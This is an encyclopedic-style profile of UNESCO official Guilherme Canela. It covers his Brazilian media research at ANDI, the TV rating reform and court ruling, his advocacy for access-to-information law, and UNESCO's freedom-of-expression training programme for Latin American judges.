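# Guilherme Canela: from Brazilian media research to freedom of expression and digital policy at UNESCO

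## Education, posts and the institutions Canela worked for

Guilherme Canela de Souza Godoi is a Brazilian political scientist who works for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science, culture and communication. Since January 2025 he has directed its Division for Digital Inclusion and Policies and Digital Transformation, in Paris. He previously headed its section for freedom of expression and the safety of journalists, and before that he worked for the agency in Montevideo and Brasília. From 2000 to 2008 he ran media research at ANDI, the Brazilian News Agency for Children's Rights.

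His name appears in several forms. He signs most of his articles "Guilherme Canela". SDG Academy's short profile, *Guilherme Canela Godoi*, uses that form in its heading and his full name in its first line. The organisers of a media conference in Tallinn shortened his name differently, in Human Rights Estonia's *Guilherme C. Godoi*. A Canadian parliamentary committee welcomed him by his full name and then gave the floor to "Mr. de Souza Godoi", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. All these names appear with the same UNESCO posts, so they refer to one person. Anyone looking for his work has to search under both Canela and Godoi.

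Most of the public facts about his career come from profiles that conference organisers post to introduce speakers. The fullest is IDSF's *Guilherme Canela Godoi*, from a digital security forum connected with the Austrian Institute of Technology. Its opening paragraph matches the one in Paris Peace Forum's *Guilherme Canela de Souza Godoi* almost word for word. Canela or UNESCO probably supplied the text to both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. For dates, a news report or signed article from the time is better evidence.

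### Education and career

Canela has a bachelor's degree in international relations from the University of Brasília and a master's in political science from the University of São Paulo. The profiles are consistent on both degrees but don't give the years or the subject of his master's thesis.

His training shows in his writing, where he treats the media as a matter of government policy as much as of journalism. In *Las políticas públicas sobre comunicación y su incidencia en la sociedad*, Canela (2021) complained that communication scholars had spent decades studying media policy in isolation. He wanted them to work with lawyers, political scientists, psychologists and computer engineers, and warned that research without those fields would have little practical effect.

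Canela worked at ANDI from 2000 to 2008, according to IDSF. ANDI is a non-governmental organisation that monitors how newspapers cover children and social policy. Canela (2007) wrote in *Media and Public Communications Policies* that it covered 131 newspapers, nearly 50 of them Brazilian, in 11 Latin American countries. ANDI used the data to train journalists and to press newsrooms for better coverage. Canela coordinated the research on media and journalism, which included surveys of reporting on education, violence, health, sexual abuse and drugs. He co-wrote ten books that ANDI published in a series on media and social mobilisation. He signed the 2007 article as a member of ANDI, which confirms independently of the profiles that he was there for part of this period.

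He had other roles in Brazil. *CANELA Guilherme*, a profile from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists him as a senior member of a Ministry of Justice working group on the rating system for television programmes. He was also an associated researcher at the University of Brasília's centre for the study of media and politics, and a research consultant to a UN crime prevention institute and to a journalism prize named after the racing driver Ayrton Senna.

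Canela's first known UNESCO post was coordinator of communication and information at its office in Brazil. On the opening day of a 2009 seminar in Brasília about the right to see government records, the public news agency Agência Brasil reported an interview he had given in that role to the radio station Rádio Nacional. So he had joined UNESCO within about a year of leaving ANDI. Profiles usually go from ANDI to Montevideo without mentioning the Brasília job, although IDSF credits him with a part in making Brazil's access-to-information law.

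Canela served in Montevideo as regional adviser for communication and information for Latin America and the Caribbean. IDSF says he held the post for eight years but gives no start or end date. He was there in 2018, according to his profile in a conference programme that year, Sched's *Guilherme Canela de Souza Godoi*. He had moved to Paris by July 2021, when he gave his post in an article as chief of the section there. If the eight years are exact, he arrived in Montevideo between 2010 and the middle of 2013 and left between 2018 and the middle of 2021. The profiles don't show when the Paris post began.

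In his Montevideo post, Canela coordinated the judges' initiative, UNESCO's programme to train Latin American judges in freedom of expression law, and handled journalist safety issues in the region. He was also secretary of the regional committee of Memory of the World, the UNESCO programme that protects archives and other documentary heritage. According to IDSF, he also chaired a consultative committee on children and media in Uruguay, continuing an interest from his time at ANDI.

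As chief of the Section for Freedom of Expression and Safety of Journalists in Paris, he spoke for UNESCO on press freedom, disinformation and the regulation of online platforms. He still held that title on 11 November 2024, when he joined a round table at the Paris Peace Forum. OERcamp's *Guilherme Canela*, from a 2025 conference on open educational resources, dates his directorship to January 2025. Digital Watch's *Exploring Frontier technologies for harnessing digital public good and advancing Digital Inclusion* (2025), a session summary from that May, calls him "newly appointed", which is consistent with that date. Profiles that call him section chief, including IDSF's, are therefore out of date.

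The promotion also changed Canela's field of work. UNESCO had advertised the post in 2024, and its notice, *Director Division for Digital Inclusion and Policies and Digital Transformation*, lists the duties as access to information, digital inclusion, multilingualism online (including Indigenous languages), digital policy and the Memory of the World programme. Freedom of expression as such belongs to another division. The director also serves as secretary of the Information for All Programme (IFAP), through which governments cooperate on access to information and digital policy. Marielza Oliveira, a Brazilian-born official with a background in the UN's development programme, had led the division earlier, according to ICEGOV's *Marielza Oliveira*.

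Khaled El-Enany of Egypt became UNESCO's Director-General on 15 November 2025, during Canela's first year as director. The first phase of what UNESCO describes as a reform and modernisation process, UNESCO80, began around the same time. Canela kept his post. Digital Watch's *UNESCO IFAP focuses on digital inclusion* names him as director and IFAP secretary in 2026, the programme's 25th anniversary year. So does Internet Society NGO's *UNESCO*, a report on a 2026 conference in Yerevan to which he sent a video address. Neither report shows whether he still held the post in the last months of 2026, though there is no sign of a successor. The 2024 notice offered a two-year renewable contract, and if UNESCO hired him on those terms, his first contract ends around January 2027.

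### How UNESCO works

An official at Canela's level can propose, advise and organise, but member states take the decisions. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, describes this arrangement. UNESCO had 194 member states in March 2025. They meet in the General Conference, which sets the organisation's direction, approves its programme and budget, and adopts its formal standards. Between those meetings, an Executive Board of 58 elected states meets twice a year to check on progress. The Secretariat, the staff under the Director-General, carries out both bodies' decisions.

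Five programme sectors do most of the Secretariat's substantive work: education, natural sciences, social and human sciences, culture, and communication and information. An Assistant Director-General leads each sector. Sectors contain divisions, each under a director, and divisions contain sections, each under a chief. Canela has spent his whole UNESCO career in the Communication and Information Sector. *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), an April chart of the Secretariat by Japan's education ministry (MEXT), shows Mariya Gabriel of Bulgaria as the sector's head.

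The sector has two divisions, according to UNESCO's vacancy notice. One covers freedom of expression, media development and media literacy, and the name of Canela's old section suggests it belonged there. Canela now directs the other, where two section chiefs and the head of a smaller unit report to him. He reports to the Assistant Director-General. Outsiders often confuse these levels. The Canadian committee, for example, introduced him as chief of a "division" when he was running a section.

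His second title, IFAP secretary, can also be misread. A council of member states governs the programme, and a smaller bureau works for the council between meetings. The secretary organises their sessions, circulates information and sees that staff act on their decisions. He can shape the agenda through the papers he prepares, but he has no vote.

UNESCO also has 54 field offices, including those in Brasília and Montevideo. Twenty are regional, 30 are national and four are liaison offices. Field office staff work closer to national ministries, courts and parliaments than staff at headquarters do. Canela worked in field offices for about a decade before he moved to Paris.

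UNESCO's staff mostly produce advice and training. In *The Role of UNESCO in the Digital Era with Guilherme Canela*, a video lecture for an online course on elections, Canela (2022) described five functions, none of which involves giving orders to a state. UNESCO works as a laboratory of ideas, publishing policy briefs and toolkits. It trains people, such as journalists and election officials. It sets standards, and his example was the recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence that the General Conference had recently approved. It collects examples of good practice from different countries, and it brings governments and other groups together to cooperate.

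Canela openly acknowledged that limit while he worked in Montevideo. After a consultation with Latin American legislators in Bogotá, he told the German broadcaster DW that UNESCO's job had been "to build bridges" and that any change in regulation remained a sovereign matter for each country. In Nepali Times' *Balancing free expression with fake news on social media*, he described a later visit to Nepal, where UNESCO and the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a body that links national parliaments, arranged a similar discussion of international standards, which lawmakers were free to ignore.

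UNESCO's conventions are treaties, which impose legal duties on the states that ratify them. A recommendation of the General Conference carries political weight but creates no legal duty, and the Secretariat's guidelines rank lower still. The platform guidelines, which occupied much of Canela's time in Paris, belong to this last group and can influence a law only if a national parliament, regulator or court chooses to use them.

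Funding also limits UNESCO's work. When the United States and Israel stopped paying in 2011, UNESCO lost about 22% of its regular budget and turned to voluntary contributions, many of which donors reserve for particular projects. Goitsemang found that dependence on these contributions had skewed the organisation's priorities. Donors can thus influence its work without a vote in the General Conference. The United States rejoined in 2023 but is due to leave again in December 2026, and Goitsemang expects freedom of expression to be among the programmes that suffer. Canela's job description includes raising money from outside the regular budget.

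### The three-part test

Canela based many of his arguments during his UNESCO years on international human rights law, especially Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights, the main human rights treaty of the Americas. He noted that both protect the right to seek, receive and impart information. A policy that only widens the right to speak therefore covers only part of what these articles protect. He also uses the right to seek information to defend access-to-information laws.

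Neither article makes the right absolute. For the limits, human rights lawyers use a rule known as the three-part test, which comes chiefly from Article 19 of a later treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. A government that restricts expression has to satisfy three conditions:

1. A law must set out the restriction, in terms clear enough for people to know in advance what it forbids.
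2. The restriction must serve a legitimate aim from a short list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. It must be necessary and proportionate. If a milder measure would work, the government has to use that one, and the damage to free expression must not outweigh the benefit.

Suppose someone sends thousands of voters the wrong date for an election. A parliament could make it an offence to knowingly publish a false voting date, with a modest fine and a duty to correct the message. Such a law would probably meet the conditions, because its wording is narrow, it protects other people's right to vote, and it leaves the rest of the campaign alone. A law against "fake news about elections" has the same aim but would probably fail the first condition, because nobody could tell in advance what it covers. An order to block the whole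 messaging service until the polls close would fail the third, because it would silence millions of lawful conversations to stop one false message.

Lawyers can usually agree on whether a statute exists and what it is for. They disagree much more about whether it is necessary, because that depends on facts that are often disputed, such as how much harm a falsehood does and whether a correction would reach the people who saw it. Two people who accept the whole test can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same law. The Covenant binds states, not companies, so it does not directly govern a platform that removes a post under its own rules.

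The American Convention, which applies to Brazil, is stricter in one respect. Article 13 generally forbids censorship before publication and allows only liability afterwards, on conditions much like those of the three-part test. It makes an express exception for public entertainments, which a law may censor in advance, but only to regulate access to them for the moral protection of children and adolescents.

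## Press research and television ratings in Brazil

Before Canela worked on media law at UNESCO, he studied how often Brazilian newspapers wrote about it. In partnership with the Ford Foundation, ANDI extended its press monitoring to public communications policies, which cover matters such as who gets a broadcasting licence, how many outlets one company may own, and what television may show at which hour. Canela coordinated the research and published the results in his 2007 article. He wanted to know how newspapers, which are expected to scrutinise public policy, behave when the policy affects their own owners.

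### The 2007 press survey

ANDI's researchers searched 53 newspapers, from every Brazilian state, and four national weekly magazines for about 100 keywords, such as "concentration of ownership" and "television regulation". They searched every magazine issue from 2003 to 2005 and 93 days of newspapers, with 31 days drawn at random from each year and balanced across months and days of the week. They then checked the results by hand. According to ANDI (2007), the agency's longer report on the survey, they excluded readers' letters, texts under 500 characters and items that used a keyword in an unrelated sense. That left 1,184 news reports, columns, editorials and interviews.

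Canela found very little coverage. The average newspaper ran 0.19 items a day, or about one every five days. Half of all the items dealt with media content, such as the quality of television programmes. Only 11.7% dealt mainly with the structure of the market or its regulation. Just 0.3% of items mentioned who owned the industry, and 0.4% mentioned ownership by politicians and their relatives, although politicians' families controlled many regional outlets. ANDI reported that 82.2% of items did not mention citizens, and those that did mostly described them as consumers.

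Coverage also came in bursts. One followed a 2004 proposal, backed by the journalists' national federation, for a federal council of journalists that would regulate the profession as the bar association does for lawyers. The survey found 89 items on the bill, and nearly 80% of them opposed it outright without giving the other side equal space. The word "censorship" appeared in 15% of the whole sample, but only 0.3% of items, about four, discussed what censorship is. The phrase "freedom of expression" appeared in 10.7% of items, and 0.3% examined it. Canela concluded that newspapers used both terms as catchphrases.

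The figures on censorship are good evidence for that narrow conclusion. The council is harder to interpret, because an editor could oppose a disciplinary body for journalists on principle as easily as from self-interest. Leaving out the other side is poor reporting either way, but it doesn't show which motive the editor had.

### Whether ownership explains the silence

Canela grouped the outlets by their owners' other media holdings and calculated the average share of the 1,184 items supplied by an outlet in each group. Outlets whose owners had a television station averaged 1.47%, those with radio but no television averaged 1.61%, and those with neither averaged 6.2%. Canela thought the most likely explanation was that media groups avoid subjects that touch their business interests. He concluded that laws against owning several kinds of media help, because separately owned outlets keep a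 check on one another.

The 6.2% is weaker evidence than it looks. One magazine, Carta Capital, supplied about 131 items, half the magazine total and 11.1% of the whole sample. Canela described it as unconnected to the traditional media companies, so it belongs in the group with no broadcasting interests. The sampling inflated its weight because the researchers counted every magazine issue but only 93 of 1,096 newspaper days, about one in twelve. Multiplying the newspaper items by twelve to make up for the missing days cuts Carta Capital's share from 11.1% to about 1%.

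How much of the 6.2% comes from Carta Capital depends on how many outlets were in its group. Canela's article doesn't list them, but the individual shares in ANDI's report limit the group's possible size. Without O Globo and Época, which belong to the Globo television group, the six highest shares average 6.0%, so a group that averages 6.2% has at most five members. If it has five, the other four average about 5.0%. If it has three, the other two average about 3.8%. If it has two, the other has 1.3%, which is less than the average for television owners. Carta Capital thus accounts for at least a fifth of the figure, and possibly for the entire gap.

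Items per issue make a fairer comparison. The counts below follow from the percentages that ANDI published.

| Outlet | Items | Issues searched | Items per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| O Estado de S. Paulo (daily) | 92 | 93 | 0.99 |
| Folha de S. Paulo (daily) | 80 | 93 | 0.86 |
| Carta Capital (weekly) | 131 | about 156 | 0.84 |
| O Globo (daily) | 35 | 93 | 0.38 |
| Época (weekly) | 51 | about 156 | 0.33 |
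| Veja (weekly) | 52 | about 156 | 0.33 |
| IstoÉ (weekly) | 31 | about 156 | 0.20 |

On this measure Carta Capital is level with the two big São Paulo dailies, and Canela's pattern partly holds. O Estado ran 2.6 times as many items as O Globo on the same 93 days. In Salvador, A Tarde ran more than three times as many as Correio da Bahia, which belonged to a local political group with other media holdings. The magazines give the pattern less support, since Época, from the Globo group, matched Veja and exceeded IstoÉ.

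Canela chose these pairs himself, and his comparison doesn't control for a newspaper's size, readership or location. Location clearly mattered, since newspapers in São Paulo state published almost seven times the national average. They may have had more pages and more specialist reporters. Canela also cited American research by Sanghee Kweon, who found that three news magazines covered media mergers more favourably than mergers in other industries. Kweon's finding is evidence of bias in tone, whereas the Brazilian averages measure the volume of coverage. Ownership remains a plausible cause of the thin coverage, but the survey doesn't establish that it was the cause, and it doesn't directly test what a ban on cross-ownership would do.

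### The rating system and its reform

Thirty-eight of the survey's items concerned the TV rating system (*classificação indicativa*), which labels programmes by suitable age and links the labels to broadcasting hours. Canela was directly involved in this policy.

The legal dispute over ratings goes back to Brazil's 1988 constitution, which followed two decades of military rule. The constitution bans political, ideological and artistic censorship, but it also requires the federal government to rate entertainment "for indicative effect" and to inform the public of the ages and hours for which a show is unsuitable. Two years later Congress passed a children's statute whose article 254 penalised any station that broadcast a programme outside its authorised hours or without announcing its rating. Lawyers disagreed about whether a rating that the constitution calls indicative could carry a penalty.

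The Ministry of Justice, which runs the ratings system, revised its rules for cinema in 2004 and then turned to television. It convened a working group of officials, prosecutors, civil society organisations and broadcasters. An online questionnaire and public hearings in every region followed. The ITU profile is the only source for Canela's membership of the group, because the ministry's own account, in the preface to Chagas, Romão and Leal's *Classificação Indicativa no Brasil* (2006), doesn't name the members.

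His other contributions are better documented. In the first half of 2006, ANDI wrote a long study of ratings under an agreement with the ministry, and Canela coordinated the text. ANDI published it that year as a book, *Classificação Indicativa*. The ministry's 2006 manual credits him as its writer and as one of three organisers. He was therefore defending a policy he had helped to design, so his writing on it should be read as advocacy.

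Canela, in *Manual da Classificação Indicativa*, set out a method with three steps:

1. The analyst describes what happens in the programme: who the characters are, what they do to each other, how much nudity there is, which weapons or drugs appear.
2. The analyst identifies the themes, such as urban violence or children's rights, and how the programme treats them.
3. The analyst grades how intense the material is in that context, and this leads to the rating.

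The criteria were meant to lead any two people who applied them to a similar result. Canela wanted ratings to distinguish a film about the damage done by violence from one that celebrates it. Counting scenes alone would be more mechanical but would treat the two alike. Making this distinction requires an official to judge what a scene endorses, and critics accused the ministry of trying to steer culture.

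In February 2007 the ministry issued the new television rules as ordinance 264/07. Stations could now rate their own programmes, subject to the ministry's approval, and could appeal within the ministry or go to court. News programmes were exempt. The ministry could move a programme to a later slot, the last of which began at 23:00, but it could not order cuts or take a programme off the air. The ordinance reaffirmed that the hours were compulsory and applied them in local time throughout the country.

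The broadcasters' association, ABERT, called this prior censorship. ANDI replied in a ten-point pamphlet, *Classificação Indicativa*, that the ordinance had done the opposite, because advance review by the ministry had been compulsory under earlier rules and was now an exception. The pamphlet also listed editorials backing the policy in Folha, O Estado, Carta Capital and Veja. Canela's ownership theory would roughly predict this support from print titles, although the list comes from ANDI, which campaigned for the policy, and the music channel MTV Brasil also supported it.

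### Canela's argument for ratings

In a chapter for Chagas and colleagues, Canela argued that television ratings serve two purposes. They help families make informed choices about what to watch, and they protect people's rights, above all those of children, who cannot vote and have few organisations to speak for them. He argued that the state may ask broadcasters to follow ratings because the airwaves are public property that companies use under temporary licences.

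He denied that this conflicted with free expression. Ratings did not alter programmes, and no official could stop a child from watching them. He argued that no right is absolute when rights conflict, citing a 2003 Supreme Court judgment against a publisher of antisemitic books. The constitution gives "absolute priority" to the rights of children but not to those of broadcasters.

In the chapter, Canela quoted American paediatricians who link violence on screen to aggression, but he did not rest his case on them. For every study that shows an effect, he wrote, another shows the opposite. He instead treated ratings as a social pact. He argued that childhood is partly a social invention, which societies redefine. England, for example, once accepted child labour and now condemns it, though ten-year-olds have hardly changed biologically. A society may likewise decide, in his view, that children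 should have a world somewhat separate from that of adults, and ask broadcasters to respect it.

This protects the policy from disputes over psychology, but makes it harder to show necessity, the third condition of the three-part test. Without evidence of harm, it is hard to explain why a programme must wait until 21:00 when 20:00 might do. A compulsory hour needs that justification, while a label that only informs parents hardly does. Canela may have seen the problem, because he later relied more on harm. In an interview in Macedo, Pires and Anjos's *Liberdade de Expressão e os Direitos de Crianças e Adolescentes* (2014), a ministry volume produced with UNESCO, he said paediatric researchers apparently had little doubt that frequent exposure to some content causes problems.

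The chapter was also ambiguous about whether the hours were binding. Canela noted that, because of Brazil's time zones, a programme shown at 23:00 in São Paulo during summer time could be seen at 20:00 in Acre, in the far west, so children there had less protection. He called this absurd and observed that stations ignored the hours there without punishment. Yet a few pages earlier he had used that same freedom to ignore the hours as evidence that ratings were not censorship. The argument works for advisory ratings, but the reform he was helping to write made the hours compulsory, and the manual barred stations from showing programmes outside them.

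In 2007, ANDI argued that the rating was "indicative" for families, who could disregard it, but that stations had to keep to the hours so that families received the advice in time. It estimated that the time-zone rule affected up to 26 million children and adolescents during summer time. Broadcasters cited technical and financial difficulties. ANDI replied that networks already rearranged their schedules for summer time and elections.

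### The broadcasters' case

Gustavo Binenbojm, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro's state university, argued the broadcasters' side in the volume by Macedo and colleagues. He began with the constitution's verbs, which are "indicate", "inform" and "recommend". A separate article of the constitution, on economic planning, contrasts what is "indicative" for private companies with what is "determining" for the state, so the drafters knew how to write a binding rule. An "authorised" hour also implies a licence to speak, which the constitution forbids. These arguments are hard to rebut from the text.

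Binenbojm also argued that parents know their own children, while the state has to rate for an average child. Parents in a plural society disagree about what is suitable, and he saw no reason for a ministry to decide for them. He thought its job was to supply information and make tools available, such as devices that block channels. He warned that a station wanting an early slot will bargain with officials over scenes, so a rule about hours ends up affecting content, even though the ministry has no power to order cuts. In his view, stations could regulate themselves.

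Self-regulation was the weakest part of the case. In 1993 ABERT published an ethics code with guidelines that would have allowed stations to rate their own programmes, but according to ANDI it never put the code into practice. A later justice minister invited the networks to write their own codes, with no result. In his interview, Canela said American regulators had found blocking chips of little use because many parents did not understand the ratings or use the device. He added that many parents are not at home in the early evening. He favoured co-regulation, in which companies run the system and the state steps in if they fail.

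ANDI found that 13 of the 18 countries it examined restricted when some programmes could air, among them Sweden, Germany and the United States. This is strong evidence that such rules are compatible with democracy, but it doesn't show that Brazil's constitution allowed them.

In the interview, Canela compared tying broadcast hours to ratings with the ban on publishing exit polls before voting ends, which delays speech without suppressing it. But he also said that international standards require parliament to set such rules by law and a regulator independent of the government of the day to apply them. This counted against the Brazilian arrangement, in which a government ministry wrote the detailed rules and applied them.

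### The Supreme Court ruling

The penalties had been before the Supreme Court since 2001, when a political party, the PTB, challenged article 254 in case ADI 2404. The rapporteur, Justice Dias Toffoli, agreed with the broadcasters. In passages that Binenbojm quoted while the case was still open, Toffoli reasoned that the constitution already balanced free expression and child protection by having the state inform parents and leaving the decision to them. In his view, a penalty for ignoring the recommended hour turned that information into a prohibition.

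The court finished the case on 31 August 2016. A majority followed Toffoli and struck out the words in article 254 that punished stations for broadcasting outside the authorised hours. On the main dispute, the court ruled against the position Canela and ANDI had defended. It left the ratings themselves in place, which supports Canela's more basic claim that labelling programmes is not censorship.

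Stations must still display a programme's rating, and article 254 still penalises those that don't. A court can also hold a broadcaster liable for abuses that harm children. The ministry still recommends hours for each age rating, but they are no longer binding. The time-zone rule also lost its force when the penalty was removed, so a network that shows a late-night programme hours early in Acre does not risk a fine under article 254 if it displays the rating.

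## Access to information and the training of judges, from Brasília and Montevideo

When Canela joined UNESCO's Brasília office, Brazil's constitution had guaranteed access to public information for about twenty years, but Congress had not passed a law to implement the guarantee. People could ask a ministry for a document, but no general law set out how officials should handle the request or how long they had to answer.

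### The argument for an access law

In his 2009 interview with Rádio Nacional, which Agência Brasil reported, Canela said that in some countries people get official information only if they know someone who holds it, which he called a privilege, not a right. In his view, public information belongs to the citizens whose taxes pay for it, not to the official who produces it. He gave as a model Sweden, where the state has to answer immediately if a resident asks why so many teachers at a school are on leave.

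Brazil already published budget data through an online Transparency Portal. Canela praised the portal but wanted a firmer legal basis for it, so that people would see the data as something the state owed them. He also wanted the law to cover how officials file records, so that documents would not disappear.

Ownership is a good argument against making secrecy the default, but it helps less in deciding the exceptions. The Swedish resident may be entitled to know how many teachers are on leave, but probably not to read their medical files, even though the state may hold both. An access law still has to set that limit and establish who settles disputes about it.

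*Acesso à Informação e Controle Social das Políticas Públicas* (2009), a 132-page book edited by Canela and Nascimento, made the case at greater length. ANDI published it with the freedom of expression organisation Article 19. The book grew out of a 2007 seminar in Brasília for journalists, officials and campaigners. Its introduction opens with Kafka's story of a man who waits for years beside an open door because a doorkeeper won't let him in.

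The book's main argument is about unequal information. People delegate work to mayors, teachers and mechanics, who then know more about it than the people they serve. Suppose a mayor wins an election by promising three schools and then announces that the town can't afford them. Voters can trust the mayor or check the accounts. Canela and Nascimento thought trust was worth building but not enough, because a mayor who wants to spend the money elsewhere gains from keeping voters ignorant. They also argued that people need information to use their other rights. The parents of a disabled child can insist on a place in an ordinary school only if they know the child is entitled to one.

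Brazil adopted its access-to-information law on 18 November 2011. The bodies it covers include all three branches of government, the audit courts and public prosecutors, according to Artigo 19's *Participação e Controle Social da Administração Pública* (2013). IDSF says Canela took an active part in discussing and implementing the law. The interview and the book confirm that he publicly campaigned for it before the government sent its bill to Congress, but they don't show whether he influenced any particular clause.

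His part in implementing the law is less clear. In *Cooperação internacional e transferência de políticas públicas no campo da comunicação social*, a master's dissertation on UNESCO and Brazilian broadcasting, Mello (2013) reports that a UNESCO employee said the organisation helped train officials at the government's request. Canela had moved to Montevideo by November 2012, six months after the law took effect. Mello still had trouble finding information on government websites.

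### Media indicators and the broadcasting studies

In June 2010, Canela presented UNESCO's media development indicators to the human rights committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. The indicators are a checklist for judging whether a country's laws and institutions allow free and varied media. They cover regulation, diversity of ownership, the media's role in democratic debate, professional training and infrastructure. An assessor might ask whether the body that awards broadcasting licences is independent of the government.

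Canela said UNESCO would first apply the indicators in 20 countries and aimed to cover all its members by 2015, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *UNESCO will choose 20 nations for immediate application of media indicators* (2010). Brazil had no starting date. The committee's president, Iriny Lopes, expected the document to encourage new bills.

A single checklist used for every country can fit some of them badly. An official at Brazil's communications ministry told Mello that one UNESCO survey included a question about how many stations Indigenous communities ran. The ministry had no figure, because these communities applied for ordinary community licences. The official thought it would be wrong to infer from the missing number that Brazil cared less about them.

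UNESCO followed the indicators with three studies of broadcasting and media regulation in February 2011. One of them, *O ambiente regulatório para radiodifusão* (Mendel and Salomon, 2011), set out best practices for Brazil. The research covered ten other countries, including Britain, Chile, South Africa and Malaysia.

Brazil's main broadcasting law dated from 1962, and nine public bodies shared the work of regulation. Mello's summary of the consultants' recommendations includes these:

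- an independent regulator, with a formal review of each station's record before its licence expires
- stronger limits on ownership, including ownership of several kinds of media
- more money and independence for the public broadcaster, EBC
- more FM frequencies for community stations, which could also form networks and carry some advertising

Canela told Mello that he had coordinated the publication of the studies, and that the recommendations were the consultants' opinions and not necessarily UNESCO's. This distinction matters for an organisation that has to respect its members' sovereignty, but it is weak on the main recommendation, an independent regulator, which he also noted is among UNESCO's own indicators. The ownership limits also match what he had concluded from ANDI's newspaper survey. That doesn't show he steered the consultants, who could have found both ideas in other democracies.

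Mello interviewed ten people between October 2012 and January 2013 to find out whether the studies had influenced the debate on reform. Two were from UNESCO, including Canela, and four were current or former ministry officials. The rest came from EBC, a newspaper, the broadcasters' association ABERT and the press association ABI. One ministry official credited Canela with reviving UNESCO's work on communication and development in Brazil. ABERT's legal director saw the studies as a contribution to debate but not as a portrait of Brazilian broadcasting, since the consultants had spent little time in the country. The newspaper editor dismissed them as an "extraterrestrial" view.

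Mello concluded that the studies had led only to "lesson drawing", a term for looking to other countries' experience for ideas. She found that UNESCO had held no debates to publicise the results and called this a missed opportunity. Most of the people who declined her interview requests said they didn't know the reports or were uncomfortable with the subject, which supports her view.

Better publicity might not have been enough. A retired ministry official told Mello that a government group had started work on a new broadcasting law in 2010, but media owners attacked the plan before the group had written a draft. The UNESCO employee said the organisation had not promoted reform because the government had not asked it to. Mello's ten interviews are good evidence of little early influence, but she finished within about two years of publication, too soon to rule out later influence.

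### Why UNESCO turned to judges

In Montevideo, Canela continued to work on access to information. According to IDSF, he had a part in Paraguay's access law and observed Uruguay's open government process. He also had roles in Memory of the World and in work on children and the media, and he coordinated the judges' initiative, the best-documented part of his work there.

Orme (2018) described the programme for UNESCO in *Escuela para Jueces* after attending a course in Asunción, Paraguay. The programme's planners had found that Latin American judges, prosecutors and lawyers rarely studied freedom of expression as a central part of their training. Many countries had also kept restrictive laws from periods of dictatorship. A judge who knew only the national code might enforce such a law without asking whether it conflicted with the constitution or a human rights treaty.

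In Paraguay, access to information has depended heavily on the courts. In 2007 a journalist asked a small town for the names, duties and pay of its employees. The town refused, and the journalist lost in the lower courts. The national ombudsman then took the case to the Supreme Court, which ordered the town to publish the payroll. The list included officials' relatives and people with no apparent job. A newspaper then demanded the national payroll, and the public anger that followed helped push a stalled access bill through in 2014. The new law created no independent body to enforce it, so people whose requests fail still depend on judges.

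The payroll ruling is a good argument for working with judges, but it isn't evidence that the courses work, because the Supreme Court decided the case before the 2014 law passed and UNESCO held its first courses in Paraguay in 2015.

### What the courses taught

UNESCO ran short seminars in person and longer courses online. Its main partners were a network of judges' schools, the freedom of expression rapporteur of the Organization of American States, and the Ibero-American Judicial Summit, which brings together the heads of national judiciaries. The Knight Center, a journalism training centre at the University of Texas, supplied the online platform. Its director, Rosental Calmon Alves, explained the unusual partnership by saying that protecting free expression required "all the pieces of the puzzle" (Órgano Judicial de Panamá, 2015).

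The online course's six weekly modules covered international law on expression, access to public information, the prosecution of crimes against journalists, media regulation and diversity, and disputes about online speech. In 2017 UNESCO added a 300-page manual for judges' schools. Catalina Botero, a former rapporteur, supervised its writing.

A defamation case shows what the training adds. Suppose a reporter writes that a mayor has put relatives on the town payroll, and the mayor files a criminal complaint under a code that allows prison. A judge who looks only at the code might ask whether the article damaged the mayor's reputation and stop there. The three-part test requires more:

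1. The judge checks whether the code defines the offence clearly enough for the reporter to have known what it forbade.
2. The judge asks what the charge is meant to protect. The mayor's reputation is a legitimate aim.
3. The judge asks whether a criminal penalty is necessary and proportionate. Public hiring concerns every taxpayer, and a correction or civil damages could repair the harm if the story is wrong. A prison sentence would also discourage other reporters from looking at payrolls.

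The judge would probably dismiss the charge. If the reporter had knowingly invented the story, the mayor would have a much stronger claim to damages, but prison could still be disproportionate.

The courses used real disputes of this kind. In one, Venezuelan courts convicted a former officer of defaming the armed forces over his answer to a television interviewer's hypothetical question about the army's treatment of prisoners. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights later ruled against the conviction. A trial judge who knows such rulings can apply them at the start and spare the defendant years of appeals. Orme describes almost the same test for refused information requests, in which the government must justify keeping a document secret.

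### Enrolment and expansion

The first online course, a pilot for Mexico in 2014, attracted more than 900 people, and a regional course in 2017 attracted 2,200 from 19 countries. By early 2020 more than 9,600 people had taken part, according to the Knight Center for Journalism in the Americas' announcement *Course on freedom of expression for judicial operators in Ibero-America opens applications*. In the same announcement, Canela gave a total of more than 13,000, which included other kinds of training.

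Most participants were not judges, so the programme's totals are not counts of judges trained. Orme's breakdown by profession adds up to 6,553 people, of whom 1,836, or 28%, were judges or magistrates. Nearly half were other court officials, and 787 were prosecutors. Training prosecutors can be useful, since they decide which charges to bring.

At a UN internet forum in Mexico in December 2016, Canela announced plans for an African version, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Judiciary Key to Protecting Freedom of Expression Online, Says UNESCO Panel*. UNESCO and Oxford University's Bonavero Institute of Human Rights offered a worldwide course in English in 2021. In 2023 they launched a five-week version in seven languages, and more than 8,000 people signed up, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Over 8,000 Enrolled in the UNESCO-Oxford Massive Open Online Course*. By then Canela was in Paris,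 and the programme had added training on artificial intelligence for courts.

For the tenth anniversary in September 2023, UNESCO reported a total of 35,000 people in 160 countries. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Marks 10th Anniversary of Initiative to Empower Judges on Free Expression* says this included civil society representatives as well as judicial staff. The people in these totals are variously described as having enrolled, participated or received training, and those who finished a course aren't counted separately from those who dropped out.

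### Whether rulings changed

Orme gives one example that connects a course to a verdict. In 2014 gunmen killed Pablo Medina, a Paraguayan reporter who was investigating a mayor's links to drug trafficking. In December 2017 three judges convicted the former mayor of ordering the murder. One of them had attended UNESCO's 2015 seminar and later told colleagues that it had been a valuable guide, particularly to precedents for treating such a murder as an attack on press freedom as well as on the victim.

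This is encouraging but weak evidence. Orme reports the remark second-hand and doesn't name the judge. The seminar may have changed how the judge understood the crime, but a conviction also required proof that the mayor had ordered it. The court might have reached the same verdict without the seminar.

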